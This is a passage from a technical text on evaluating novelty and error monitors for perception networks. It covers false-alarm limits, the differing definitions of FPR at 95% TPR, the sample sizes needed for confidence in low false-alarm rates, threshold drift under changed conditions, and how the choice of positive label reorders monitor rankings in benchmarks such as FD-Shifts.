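Making violations ten times rarer has almost the same effect as making false alarms ten times more common. An evaluator can also work backwards from the lowest acceptable precision *P*, for instance the level below which a human operator would start to ignore alarms. The false-alarm limit is then

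*F* = *pD*(1 − *P*) / ((1 − *p*)*P*).

For half of the alarms to be correct in the example, *F* must be at most 0.06%.

Podolinsky and colleagues use the same relation to guarantee a minimum precision. They calibrate the threshold of their robot-failure detector so that, with high probability, the detection rate is at least β and the false-alarm rate is at most α. Putting β and α into the precision formula gives a lower bound on precision, which came to 58–71% even though they allowed false-alarm rates of up to 50%. Such loose limits gave such high bounds only because the robots failed often. A bound of 58% at a 50% limit requires failures in more than 40% of runs. If one run in 1,000 failed, a guaranteed detection rate of 60% at a 10% limit would guarantee a precision of only 0.6%.

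### Two meanings of "FPR at 95% TPR"

Papers on novelty detection usually report the metric FPR at 95% TPR (FPR95). Its meaning depends on which inputs the paper calls positive.

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced ODIN, treats familiar inputs as positive. A true-positive rate of 95% means that 95% of familiar inputs pass the monitor and the other 5% raise false alarms. A "false positive" is a novel input that passes, so the false-positive rate is a miss rate. In one test, the familiar inputs were the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the novel ones were 9,000 images cropped from a subset of ImageNet. The threshold rejected 500 of the familiar images. A monitor using the largest softmax probability let through 34.7% of the novel images, or about 3,120, while ODIN let through 4.3%, or about 390.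 ODIN therefore raised detection at a 5% false-alarm rate from 65.3% to 95.7%.

In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) treat novel inputs as the positive class. A true-positive rate of 95% means that the monitor catches 95% of novel inputs, and a false positive is a familiar input that it rejects. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an FPR95 of 1.5% against photographs of scenes, so at the threshold that catches 95% of the scene photographs, it rejects 15 of every 1,000 familiar images.

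| Inputs called positive | What the evaluator fixes | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5% false alarms | Miss rate on novel inputs |
| Novel | 95% detection | False-alarm rate on familiar inputs |

Lower is better under both meanings, but they can rank monitors differently. For the monitors with crossing curves, the first meaning gives 38% for A and 76% for B, while the second gives 88% for A and 20% for B.

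The two meanings sometimes appear in the same table column. Thulasidasan and colleagues copy ODIN's published figures for comparison, including 17.6% on the scene photographs. By the definitions in the two papers, 17.6% is a miss rate and their own 1.5% is a false-alarm rate, so the figures don't show that their method makes twelve times fewer errors. Their method is probably still better, because its AUROC was higher (0.996 against 0.954) and AUROC doesn't depend on which inputs count as positive.

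*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) found that studies citing one another switch between the two meanings without saying so. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues noticed the same mismatch between a widely used benchmark and a separate paper. Recent papers such as *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still use the first meaning. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines the metric as the share of novel inputs that the monitor classifies as familiar, but then interprets it as a tendency to raise false alarms. Writing "miss rate at 5% false alarms" or "false-alarm rate at 95% detection" avoids the ambiguity.

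The first version fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, which is more than one false alarm a second at 25 images a second, and the second sets no limit on the rate. Neither shows how a monitor performs at a low false-alarm rate.

### How many negatives a low limit needs

With 10,000 negatives and a limit of 0.1%, the ten highest scores determine the threshold, so a different sample of negatives would give a different threshold. If no two scores are equal, the true false-alarm rate at a threshold just below the tenth-highest score follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 9,991. This distribution has a mean of 0.1% and a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.17%. If the ROC curve rises linearly from zero to 60% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, that interval corresponds to detection rates from 3% to 10%.

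An evaluator who wants to be confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 0.1% has to set a higher threshold. The chance that the true rate exceeds 0.1% is about 3% with the threshold just below the fifth-highest score and about 7% with it just below the sixth-highest.

A false-alarm rate measured on fresh negatives also needs a confidence interval. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends Clopper–Pearson bounds, among others, for setting conservative thresholds, and the same bounds give an interval for a measured rate. If the true rate were at the upper end of a 95% interval, the chance of seeing so few alarms would be 2.5%, and if it were at the lower end, the chance of seeing so many would also be 2.5%. For ten false alarms among 10,000 negatives, the interval is 0.05% to 0.18%.

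Detection rates need intervals for the same reason, and positives are usually scarcer than negatives. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 positives, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%.

If the true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent negatives would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about *n* = 3,000. A test with no false alarms in 3,000 negatives therefore supports a rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. In general, no false alarms in *n* negatives supports a rate below about 3/*n* at the same confidence. Each false alarm raises the number of negatives needed to support a given limit.

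| False alarms in the test | Independent negatives needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1% requires at least about 3,000 negatives, even with the threshold at the highest score in the set. A limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000.

### Why frames count for less

The arithmetic assumes independent cases, but 3,000 consecutive frames are only two minutes of video at 25 frames a second. A common correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per run and ρ is the correlation between false alarms on two frames of the same run. If 10,000 frames come from 40 runs of 250 frames and ρ is 0.2, the divisor is about 51, so the frames are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. A test with no false alarms then supports a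 rate below 1.5%, compared with 0.03% if the frames were independent.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) suggests estimating a threshold's standard error with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data at random and recomputes the threshold each time. For video, the evaluator should resample whole runs, because resampling single frames treats them as independent. The bootstrap cannot give an interval when the observed false-alarm rate is zero, because every resample also has a rate of zero.

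Counting runs instead of frames removes most of the problem but requires much more data. To support a claim of a run-level false-alarm rate below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 independent runs without an alarm. With fewer than 100 normal runs, the 99% point that *TMT* uses depends almost entirely on the highest score.

### Thresholds under changed conditions

A threshold keeps its false-alarm rate only while the negatives resemble those in the calibration set. Rain or a dirty lens can raise the scores of images that the perception module still handles well, so the same threshold produces more false alarms.

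When the negatives' scores rise, the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold grows by a larger factor if the limit is lower. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and a change of weather raises all of them by half a standard deviation. A 5% false-alarm rate becomes 12.6%, two and a half times as high, while a 0.1% rate becomes 0.48%, nearly five times as high. If the shift is a whole standard deviation, the 5% rate rises about fivefold and the 0.1% rate about eighteenfold.

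Even ordinary test data can differ enough from the calibration data to raise the false-alarm rate. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that a detector calibrated on its training data raised false alarms 1.94 times as often as intended on familiar test data. The spread of the features differed between the two sets, and correcting for a shift in their average did not help.

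Detection also changes from one kind of positive to another. The main study of how to choose a threshold in advance is by Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, from the same research group as the perfect-detector experiment. They used wrong predictions as the positives and tested 24 monitors against nine threats, including unseen classes, blur and adversarial attacks. For each test, they tuned the threshold on four different sets:

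- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and images with the threat in the test
- ordinary images and images with the eight other threats
- ordinary images and images with all nine threats

Tuning on ordinary images and the threat used in testing gave the best results. With the other eight threats also in the tuning set, including the test threat no longer made a measurable difference. When the test threat was not known in advance, tuning on ordinary images alone did at least as well as adding the other eight threats. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the threats, which spreads out the scores of both correct and wrong predictions. They conclude that evaluations that assume the threat is known may not represent a monitor's performance against an unforeseen one.

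However, they chose their thresholds without a limit on false alarms. One of the two measures they maximised was the g-mean, √(*D*(1 − *F*)), which weights both error rates equally. It is higher for 95% detection with 20% false alarms (0.87) than for 60% detection with 1% (0.77). They found that the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of correct predictions, scored worse on such balanced measures, but this doesn't count against a fixed limit for a vehicle that can't tolerate false alarms. Their comparison uses ranks over 216 cases, so it shows which tuning set did better more often but not by how much.

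Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set ODIN's threshold so that its miss rate on CIFAR-100 images equaled its false-alarm rate on ordinary images. ODIN then missed 17.0% of the house numbers, down from half at a 5% false-alarm rate, but it raised false alarms on 19.6% of ordinary images. This threshold was stricter than necessary for the small ImageNet photographs, since one tuned on them would have kept both error rates at 4.7%.

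Later work tries to control the false-alarm rate during operation. *ASAT* (2025) uses a person's feedback on selected inputs to update the score and the threshold, and bounds the false-alarm rate at all times during use. The bound assumes that the feedback is correct and that the kind of novel inputs stays the same. The method covers only unseen classes, so it does not yet address rain or fog.

Podolinsky and colleagues measured how often calibrated thresholds met their false-alarm targets in 14 repeated experiments with simulated robots. A conformal threshold on each run's highest score met its target in 57–71% of the experiments on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on new ones. Some misses on familiar tasks are expected, because a conformal threshold keeps the false-alarm rate below the target on average over many calibration sets, and the rate for a single set can be higher. Their own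 procedure gives no threshold when the data cannot support the targets, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments. The thresholds it did give met the false-alarm target every time on familiar tasks and 40–86% of the time on new ones.

*A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that when evaluators set the threshold on a small random sample, the same system detected different attacks from one repetition to the next. It recommends publishing the calibration data, the final threshold and the rule used to choose it.

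### One limit or several

A fixed limit can look arbitrary, and it can decide which monitor wins. The table shows two invented monitors.

| False-alarm limit | Detection rate, X | Detection rate, Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 45% |
| 1% | 70% | 55% |

An evaluator would recommend X based on the 1% row alone but Y based on the 0.01% row alone. The choice of limit is not arbitrary if the evaluator derives it from a particular vehicle's fallback. A laboratory without a vehicle in mind can report several limits a factor of ten apart, so that readers can use the row closest to their own. But a limit ten times lower needs about ten times as many negatives for the same statistical precision.

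A single point on the curve is also noisy, as with the threshold based on ten scores. A steadier alternative is the partial area under the ROC curve, which Škvára and colleagues write as AUC@α. It is the area up to a false-alarm rate of α, divided by α so that a perfect monitor scores 1. This equals the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates up to α, so no single threshold decides the result. With 10,000 negatives and α = 1%, it depends on how the 100 highest-scoring negatives rank against the positives.

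The partial area still favours the upper end of its range. With a 1% limit, false-alarm rates below 0.1% get only a tenth of the weight, so a monitor can score well and still be useless at 0.1%. Škvára and colleagues also define a weighted area, which divides the detection rate at each point by the false-alarm rate. This is the area under the curve when the false-alarm rate is on a logarithmic axis, where each factor of ten gets the same width. A logarithmic axis never reaches zero, so the evaluator has to choose a lowest rate. With 10,000 negatives, the range from 0.01% to 0.1% depends on only ten scores, so 0.1% is a more sensible lowest rate.

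*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* recommends always publishing the whole curve on a logarithmic axis, with the detection rate at one low limit as an optional summary. Readers can then choose their own limit, which answers most of the complaint that a single limit is arbitrary. Publishing the curve does not help if the test contains the wrong kinds of positives. Škvára and colleagues found that metrics emphasising low false-alarm rates seemed to match practitioners' needs better than AUROC, but that no metric based on labelled anomalies was informative when the anomalies used to choose a detector differed from those it later met. For example, an evaluator who measures the detection rate at 0.1% false alarms in simulated rain learns little about how well the monitor would detect errors caused by a cracked lens.

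## How the choice of positives changes which monitor ranks first

Even with a fixed metric, the definition of a positive can change which of two monitors ranks first. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 taxiing frames, two monitors check the same perception module. The novelty monitor scores how much a frame differs from the training images, and the uncertainty monitor scores how much the aircraft position estimates from several copies of the network differ. Each frame is either familiar or novel, and the module's error on it is either within or beyond the contract's bound.

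| Frames | Number | Alarms, novelty monitor | Alarms, uncertainty monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, error within the bound | 900 | 9 | 5 |
| Familiar, error beyond the bound | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Novel, error within the bound | 60 | 57 | 4 |
| Novel, error beyond the bound | 20 | 19 | 15 |

If novel inputs are the positives, there are 80 positives and 920 negatives. If contract violations are the positives, there are 40 positives and 960 negatives. The same alarms then give these results:

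| Positives | Novelty monitor | Uncertainty monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs | 95% detection at 1.0% false alarms | 24% at 2.1% |
| Contract violations | 47.5% at 6.9% | 72.5% at 0.9% |

Under each label, the better monitor has both a higher detection rate and a lower false-alarm rate, so no weighting of misses against false alarms would change the ranking at these thresholds. The ranking by AUROC also depends on the label. If each monitor's score had only two values, alarm and no alarm, the novelty monitor would have the higher AUROC on novel inputs (0.97 to 0.61) and the lower AUROC on contract violations (0.70 to 0.86).

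### The frames that change sides

The two labels match on 920 of the 1,000 frames. Under both, the 900 familiar frames with small errors are negatives and the 20 novel frames with large errors are positives. On these 920 frames, the novelty monitor flags 19 of the 20 positives and raises 9 false alarms, while the uncertainty monitor flags 15 positives and raises 5 false alarms.

The ranking reverses because of the other 80 frames. The novelty monitor raises 57 alarms on the 60 novel frames that the module handles well. Under the novelty label these alarms are hits and make up three quarters of the monitor's total, but under the contract label they are 57 of its 66 false alarms. The uncertainty monitor raises 14 alarms on familiar frames with large errors. These are 14 of its 19 false alarms under the novelty label and 14 of its 29 hits under the contract label.

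The size of the reversal therefore depends on how many such frames the test contains. The table holds each monitor's alarm rate within each group fixed and changes only the group sizes, which are listed in the same order as above.

| Module in new conditions | Group sizes | Novelty label: novelty monitor | Novelty label: uncertainty monitor | Contract label: novelty monitor | Contract label: uncertainty monitor |
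|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 900, 20, 60, 20 | 95% at 1.0% | 24% at 2.1% | 47.5% at 6.9% | 72.5% at 0.9% |
| Nearly always fails | 918, 2, 4, 76 | 95% at 1.0% | 72% at 0.7% | 93% at 1.4% | 75% at 0.6% |
| Nearly always copes | 900, 20, 78, 2 | 95% at 1.0% | 8% at 2.1% | 9% at 8.5% | 70% at 1.0% |

In the second row, the novelty monitor catches about 14 more violations per 1,000 frames than the uncertainty monitor but raises about 8 more false alarms. So it also ranks first under the contract label, unless false alarms count nearly twice as much as misses. In the third row, the novelty monitor does no better on violations than random alarms would, although its results under the novelty label are the same in all three rows.

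An evaluator can change the ranking by changing only the test set. Adding 180 novel frames with large errors to the original test, such as frames from a nearly blinded camera, would raise the novelty monitor's detection rate on violations to 86% and the uncertainty monitor's to only 75%. The novelty monitor's false-alarm rate would stay at 6.9%, because it depends on the harmless novel frames, and none were added.

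### Six monitors in 54 scenarios

Guérin and colleagues looked for such changes among real monitors, using the same 54 scenarios as in their perfect-detector experiment. They compared six monitors:

- The Mahalanobis monitor fits Gaussian distributions to the network's last-layer features and measures how far a new input lies from them.
- Outside-the-Box raises an alarm when an input's features fall outside the smallest boxes that contain the training features.
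- Two monitors use the network's final outputs. One takes the largest softmax probability, and the other combines all the raw outputs into an "energy" score.
- Two more use the same two scores after ReAct, a technique that clips unusually high feature values.

For each of the 15 pairs of monitors, they ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 54 differences between the two monitors by size, then compares the total rank of the differences that favour one monitor with the total for the other. They treated a pair as different if the p-value was at most 0.05. They made these comparisons with novel inputs as the positives, and again with wrong predictions as the positives.

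Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest detection rate on wrong predictions, but not on novel inputs. The advantage of the versions with ReAct over the plain versions was also clearest on wrong predictions. Guérin and colleagues conclude that the best monitor for detecting novel inputs is not always the best for detecting wrong predictions.

The tests measure how consistently one monitor beat another, but not by how much. They probably also overstate the certainty, because the 54 scenarios are not independent. There are only three familiar data sets and two network designs, so each combination appears in nine scenarios that reuse the same familiar images. Five of the monitors used the threshold with the best F1, which depends on the label, while Outside-the-Box has no threshold to tune. Part of Outside-the-Box's change in rank may therefore come from the other monitors' thresholds.

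In a smaller experiment by Guerin and colleagues, changing the positives altered the trade-off between detection and false alarms but did not clearly reverse the ranking. They trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 79% accuracy and tested two monitors on ordinary and brightened images. Both monitors look for unusual features, one in the classifier itself and the other in a separate autoencoder. With wrong predictions as the positives, their published figures imply that the autoencoder monitor had 57% detection with 45% false alarms, while the classifier monitor had 23% detection with 23% false alarms, no better than chance. The autoencoder monitor also detected many more of the brightened images when those were the positives. Both monitors' false-alarm rates are too high for use in a vehicle.

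### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts to compare confidence scores from research communities that had rarely tested against one another. It uses six image collections: wildlife photographs, tissue slides, everyday objects, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. They tested 12 scoring methods with convolutional networks and nine with a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, and averaged most results over five training runs. The test images fall into four kinds:

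- ordinary test images
- unseen varieties of known classes, such as a new breed of ape for a classifier that knows apes
- images with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths
- images from new classes, either similar to the known ones or very different

The metric is AURC, with wrong predictions as the positives. The new-class tests leave out misclassified familiar images, so all their positives are novel inputs. The benchmark can therefore be used to compare the same scores under error labels and something close to novelty labels. The table shows this comparison for a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with AURC multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better).

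| Test images | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Damaged | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Softmax beat the Mahalanobis score in all 12 tests on ordinary images, damaged images or images of unseen varieties, across all six collections, but the Mahalanobis score won at least seven of the 11 tests on new classes.

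The ranking also changed between two scores that differ only in the last step of the calculation, the softmax score and the maximum logit, which is the network's largest raw output before the softmax. On CIFAR-100 with a convolutional network, the softmax score was better on ordinary images (70.2 against 87.6), but the maximum logit was better on new classes from Tiny ImageNet (270 against 321). A common explanation is that the overall size of the raw outputs helps to recognise novel inputs, and the softmax step discards it.

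Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. The baseline, alone or averaged over repeated runs with dropout, was the best or close to the best everywhere except on new classes. They found that novelty scores lead when the new classes are very different from the training classes, but that this lead mostly disappears when they are similar. The table above doesn't fully fit this pattern, since the Mahalanobis score beat softmax on the similar CIFAR-10 classes and lost to it on house numbers.

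"Close to the best" also overstates the results on the tissue slides. DeepGamblers, a convolutional network trained to decline uncertain cases, had a lower (better) AURC than plain softmax on ordinary images, at 4.08 compared with 10.1. On shifted tissue slides it did worse than softmax, at 218 compared with 143.

The softmax baseline's rank can also depend on numerical precision. For the transformer on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the rounding error described earlier raises the AURC of softmax from 0.95 to 3.48. The Mahalanobis score has an AURC of 1.48, so a laboratory that used standard 32-bit numbers would have ranked it ahead of softmax.

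### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer work by Li, Sha and colleagues adds detail on how the test mix affects rankings. They scored 19 monitors on familiar images mixed with images from unseen classes, counting both wrong predictions and accepted novel inputs as failures. The table shows AURC, again multiplied by 1,000, for four of these monitors on the same CIFAR-100 classifier. ViM, the last of the four, combines the network's features with its raw outputs.

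| Monitor | Similar unseen classes | Very different unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 203 | 368 |
| Energy | 206 | 346 |
| ReAct | 214 | 336 |
| ViM | 271 | 359 |

Softmax is the best of the four scores in one mix and the worst in the other, with the same label and classifier in both. On ImageNet, with a different network, softmax ranked first of the 19 on similar classes and second on very different ones. The comparison may slightly favour softmax on familiar errors, because Li, Sha and colleagues tuned the other scores' settings to detect novel inputs, and softmax has no settings.

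Softmax ranks much lower in a benchmark that uses only the novelty label. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) ranks 16 scores over eight novelty-detection tasks. By average AUROC rank, softmax came 13th and the maximum logit ninth. By the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, softmax came ninth and the maximum logit shared tenth place. Averaging the two ranks gives a tie. The maximum logit also beat softmax on most new classes in FD-Shifts, which matches the AUROC ranking but not the other one. The classifiers and most of the rival scores differ from those in FD-Shifts, so this is not a controlled comparison.

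*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) tests the same scores on novel inputs, adversarial attacks and wrong predictions. On wrong predictions, the top-ranked score also depended on the metric. DOCTOR, a score computed from all the softmax probabilities, had the highest AUROC on both networks tested, while the paper's own score, MACS, had the lowest false-positive rate.

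*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes in its literature review that careful evaluations of error detection rarely found elaborate scores better than softmax-based ones. It also cites a benchmark on medical images under changed conditions in which no score was best in all settings.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* changes the label from all missed objects to only the dangerous ones. A decision tree caught 47% of all missed objects and a naive Bayes classifier caught 39%. On the dangerous ones the order reversed, and the tree caught 23% and naive Bayes 38%. The last two percentages fit 3 and 5 cases out of 13, so the reversal comes from a difference of two images.

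The detection rate of the same study's neural-network monitor rose from 7% to 85%, the largest change of all. But the monitor raised alarms on about 8% of images in the first comparison and 77% in the second. Changing the label cannot change how many alarms a monitor raises, so the monitor or its threshold must have changed between the two comparisons. We therefore cannot infer the effect of the label from this result.

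### No ranking yet under a contract label

No published study appears to rank the same real vision monitors under a contract label and under a novelty or error label. Three studies come close:

- Sinha and colleagues use the contract label on a realistic aircraft simulator, but with a single score.
- Altieri and colleagues compare several monitors for errors beyond a bound, but on tabular data and without novelty labels.
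- Chakraborty and colleagues compare an error label with the system-failure label, but they compare the labelled states and not a set of monitors.

The reversal between novelty and contract labels in the invented test therefore rests on arithmetic and on an analogy with classifiers. The analogy is imperfect because many of the reversals in FD-Shifts and later benchmarks involve unseen classes, which hardly arise for TaxiNet. The closest match is images with changed conditions, where softmax did best in FD-Shifts, but a network that outputs numbers has no softmax probability.

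### When the rankings should agree

A monitor that catches more novel frames than another is certain to keep its lead under the error or contract label only if the lead, in frames, is larger than the number of frames that change label. Novel frames that the module handles well stop being positives, and familiar frames with an error become positives. In the worst case, only the first monitor catches the frames that are removed and only the second catches those that are added, so each label change reduces the lead by one frame. In the invented test, the novelty monitor leads by 57 novel frames (76 to 19), but 80 frames change label, so its lead is not guaranteed.

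The same condition can be put in terms of the novel share *q* and the error rates *e*ₙ (novel inputs) and *e*ᶠ (familiar inputs) used earlier for the perfect novelty detector. A lead in detection rate is certain to survive the change of label if it is larger than

(1 − *e*ₙ) + *e*ᶠ(1 − *q*)/*q*.

The first term is large when the module makes few errors under new conditions, and the second is large when it makes many errors on familiar inputs. The table applies the formula to the invented test and to the modules tested by Guérin and colleagues and by Dario and colleagues.

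| Test | *q* | *e*ₙ | *e*ᶠ | Lead certain to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented test | 8% | 25% | 2.2% | none |
| Invented test, module nearly always fails in new conditions | 8% | 95% | 0.2% | over 7.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, half the images from unseen classes | 50% | 100% | 6.3% | over 6.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, 1% of the images from unseen classes | 1% | 100% | 6.3% | none |
| Runway network, half the images with heaviest noise | 50% | 81.6% | 20.2% | over 39 points |
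| Runway network, half the images with heaviest fog | 50% | 29.3% | 20.2% | over 91 points |

This is a worst case, and many smaller leads will also hold. But it explains why comparisons can look reliable when the test set has equal numbers of images from seen and unseen classes. Novelty and error nearly coincide there, so a ten-point lead in detecting one is also a lead in detecting the other. With a realistic share of novel images, a ten-point lead on one no longer guarantees a lead on the other.

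Labels based on novelty and labels based on large error can also nearly coincide for a taxiing aircraft. In an illustration by Sinha and colleagues, rain begins 20 seconds into each of 20 simulated runs. The network was trained only on clear mornings, and its estimates degrade immediately and the aircraft leaves the runway every time. Nearly every frame before the rain is familiar and has a tolerable error, while nearly every frame after it is novel and has a large error. A test made only of such runs would rank monitors similarly under both labels. It would not show how a monitor behaves in light drizzle that the network can handle, or when the network misreads a familiar runway.

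The choice of label affects the ranking of monitors more under a low false-alarm limit than under AUROC. In the invented test, a 1% limit under the contract label allows 9 false alarms, but the novelty monitor raises 57 on the 60 harmless novel frames alone. Those 60 frames are 6% of the negatives, so they cannot lower AUROC by more than about 0.06, however the monitor scores them. Familiar frames with large errors are half of the positives, and missing them lowers both metrics substantially.

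### What an evaluation should report

The four-row table that opens this example is the most useful thing an evaluator can publish. It gives the number of frames and each monitor's alarms in every group, so a reader can recompute the result under either label or for a different mix of frames. If an airport expects 30% of its frames to be novel, and the module's error rates on novel and familiar frames stay the same, 1,000 frames there would include about 225 novel with small errors, 75 novel with large errors and 15 familiar with large errors. The novelty monitor would catch 79% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 24%, and the uncertainty monitor would catch 74% with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

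The table needs some further information to be interpretable:

- The bound on the error and the version of the perception module. Tightening the bound or retraining the network moves frames from one group to another, although the monitors may be the same.
- How the evaluator chose each threshold and with which labels. The thresholds should stay the same when only the label changes. Listing the total number of alarms would expose a change like the one in the driving study.
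- The evidence behind each group. The uncertainty monitor caught 14 of 20 familiar violations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88% if the frames are independent. If the 20 frames come from two bad runs, the evidence is much weaker.
- The source of the novel frames, with separate rows for fog, noise, damage and unseen objects. Their average can hide a condition in which the module fails and another in which it copes.

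For a system-failure label, the evaluator would split each of the four groups again by whether the aircraft later leaves the runway. Some of the eight groups would be tiny, and a detection rate based on three or four frames cannot show which of two monitors is better. Reporting the counts shows readers which rates are based on too few frames.

When footage has only novelty labels, as most footage from real runways does, the evaluator can rank the monitors as novelty detectors. To support a claim about errors, the evaluator would have to measure the true position on a random sample of both familiar and novel frames. Even a few hundred measured frames would give rough values for *e*ₙ and *e*ᶠ, which the evaluator could put into the formula above to check whether the lead in novelty detection is large enough to hold for error detection too.
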